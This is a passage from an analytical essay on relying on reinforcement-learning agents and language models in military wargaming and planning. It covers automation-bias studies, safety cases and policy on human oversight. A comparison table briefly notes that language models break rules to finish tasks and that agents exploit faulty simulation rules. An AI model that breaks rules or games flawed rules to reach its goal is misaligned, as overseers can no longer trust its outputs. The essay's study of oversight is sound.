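Defenders of agents can fairly say that human explanations are unreliable too. Emery, who admires the free-play game, remarks that people are very bad at explaining why they made a decision. An analyst can also rerun a network from the same position ten thousand times, which is impossible with a human commander.

This answers only part of the objection, because replays show which features of a plan matter in the simulation, and a commander also has to judge whether they would matter in real combat. If the attack fails, an inquiry can question an officer who chose the ford, even one who remembers the decision poorly, but it cannot question a network that chose it.

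### How officers weigh a machine's advice

People may rely on a system too much (automation bias) or reject advice that deserved their trust (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode the user's control of an AI system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk of military AI lies in how people use it and over-rely on it.

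Two recent studies of military personnel found less deference than these warnings suggest. In one, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

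Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely than the comparison group's did.

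Neither result settles the question for planners. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Both experiments also concerned targets, which are either hostile or not, whereas a staff may never find out whether a plan it rejected was better. Officers may also be more careful in a study than when they are tired and at war.

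An agent's success can also lead people to trust it too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite earlier research in which people over-relied more often on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. A staff may therefore not check a reliable agent carefully enough to catch its occasional failures. Too little trust can also be dangerous. The three report that the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

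Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans in 100 problems and picks the better one 80 times. A staff that always agrees gets 80 right. If it overrides the agent 20 times at random, it gets 68 right on average, because it rejects 16 good choices to correct four bad ones. If 12 of the 20 overrides correct a real mistake, it gets 84 right. Human review helps only if more than half of the overrides are justified.

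Before relying on an agent, a sponsor can test whether staffs catch flaws in its plans. The sponsor would give staffs a mixture of the agent's plans, some sound and some with a hidden flaw, and record what share of each kind they accept. If staffs accept 90% of both, their review does not distinguish sound plans from flawed ones.

### Speed and deliberation

Commanders under pressure may leave decisions to software to keep up. Kahn and colleagues, in the West Point study, cite the Maven Smart System, which helps US forces find targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

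Planning tools can produce options quickly, as the Air Force's DASH experiments found, but a staff could keep its original deadline and spend the hours saved studying Red's possible replies. Moorhouse adds that agreeing on the problem with the sponsor, getting approvals and analysing the results usually took longer than building the game.

RAND's social scientists deliberately made their game slow so that players could argue. Nobody has yet published a measurement of whether planning staffs deliberate more or less with faster tools, so both worries and reassurances about the tools' effect are still guesses. Observers could settle much of the question by counting how many enemy responses a staff discusses with and without the tool.

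### Which criticisms of language models carry over

Several recent critics have language models in mind. Cohen doubts that a language model will ever conduct a matrix game as a professional does. In such a game, players argue for what their actions would achieve and an umpire judges the arguments. Reinforcement-learning agents share some of the faults that critics find, but not all:

| Criticism of language models | Does it apply to a reinforcement-learning agent? |
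|---|---|
| Their training text is full of threats and coercion (Panda and Reddie) | No. The agent reads no text, and any escalation comes mostly from its reward |
| They recite history, so France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation (League and Dawson) | In another form. The agent may repeat an opening that it memorised in training |
| Repeated runs share the same bias (League and Dawson) | Yes. The simulation and the reward are the source |
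| They break rules to finish a task (Cohen) | Partly. The agent can't leave its list of moves, but it will exploit a faulty rule |
| They may not keep secrets (Cohen) | Mostly no. The agent doesn't talk, though a stolen copy would reveal how it plans |
| They draw on more information than any person and don't forget as people do (Cohen) | Only if the developers let it see more than a commander would |
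| They have no grudges and no stake in survival (Cohen) | Yes |

The limitation in the final row matters most when an agent has to stand in for an enemy commander. It matters much less when a staff is looking for weaknesses in its own plan, because a weakness is real whether or not the opponent that found it was afraid.

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, are more optimistic about language models, describing them as rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning. They reviewed 100 unclassified studies and classified games by how much room for creativity players and umpires have. Their optimism doesn't extend to reinforcement-learning agents, which choose from moves listed in advance. Their call for research on safety and explainability still applies, since a trained network's choices come with even less explanation than a language model's.

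League and Dawson suggest using reinforcement learning to find where language models go wrong. In a game simple enough to solve, researchers can compare a language model's moves with those of an optimal learned policy. This use does not require trusting the plans that reinforcement learning produces.

### Four degrees of reliance

A staff can give an agent four jobs, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before:

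| Job | What goes wrong if the agent is poor | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Sparring partner in training | Officers learn habits that fail against a real enemy | It beats a script in new scenarios, and officers who study it find no easy trick |
| Critic of the staff's plans | The staff chases false alarms, or takes silence for approval | It finds flaws that testers planted, and its objections hold up in a second simulation |
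| Source of plans | The commander chooses from a poor set | Its plans match the staff's own in blind trials, with human units carrying them out |
| Automatic choice, with no approval | Units act on a mistake before anyone notices | A long record of similar real decisions with very few failures |

Given the available evidence, these agents are most useful as critics of plans. Engineers and gunners can check a single claim, such as a warning that shelling will destroy the pontoon bridge, but if an agent writes a complete plan, the staff has to check all of it. However, an agent's failure to find flaws in a plan is only weak evidence that the plan is sound. An agent that finds all 20 flaws planted in a test could still be missing as many as 14% of flaws of the same kind, at the 95% confidence level, and it may be worse at finding flaws that the testers never imagined.

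Black and Darken's adviser would do the third job, but the published results don't yet justify that for anything larger than a small, well-modelled fight. For automatic choice, testers need about 300 comparable decisions without a single failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100 decisions. An army could collect that many for rerouting supply trucks around a blocked road, but not for campaigns, because no country fights 300 comparable ones.

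#### A safety case for each job

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI researchers have begun to adapt them to the most capable general-purpose models. A military sponsor could ask for a safety case before giving a wargame agent a more demanding job.

The case for relying on an agent that critiques river-crossing plans might rest on four claims: the agent finds most planted flaws, the simulation represents bridges and artillery well enough, the staff can tell a real objection from a false alarm, and somebody will repeat the tests after each software update. If reviewers are 90% confident in each claim, and the claims are independent, they should be about 66% confident that all four are true. Listing the claims also helps reviewers decide which tests to fund, because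 a supplier will usually have plenty of evidence for the first claim and very little for the third.

A supplier that writes its own safety case has an incentive to leave out bad news. The sponsor should therefore pay an independent team to look for flaws in the case. The case should lapse when the job, the simulation or the agent changes.

### What policy requires

Official policy covers weapons more fully than planning. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Software that recommends a river crossing to a commander is not a weapon system, so the directive doesn't govern how far the commander may rely on it.

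NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI, which cover a wider range of systems than wargaming agents, call for human responsibility and for AI that is suitably understandable and traceable. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI similarly asks for clear human responsibility and for the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs. A network whose outputs come without explanations is hard to reconcile with these requirements, though tests and records of its behaviour may satisfy them.

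The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closest to addressing the problem of people deferring to AI. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also includes measures against automation bias, but only for those weapons.

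These texts set no minimum standard for a planning agent. Under them, a commander who approves an agent's plan after a one-minute glance has arguably kept a human in charge. A headquarters that wants stricter oversight has to write its own rules. It could have the staff record their preferred plan before seeing the agent's, much as the West Point cadets answered before they received advice. It could also name the officer responsible for the choice and log each time the staff overrode the agent or changed their minds to agree with it.
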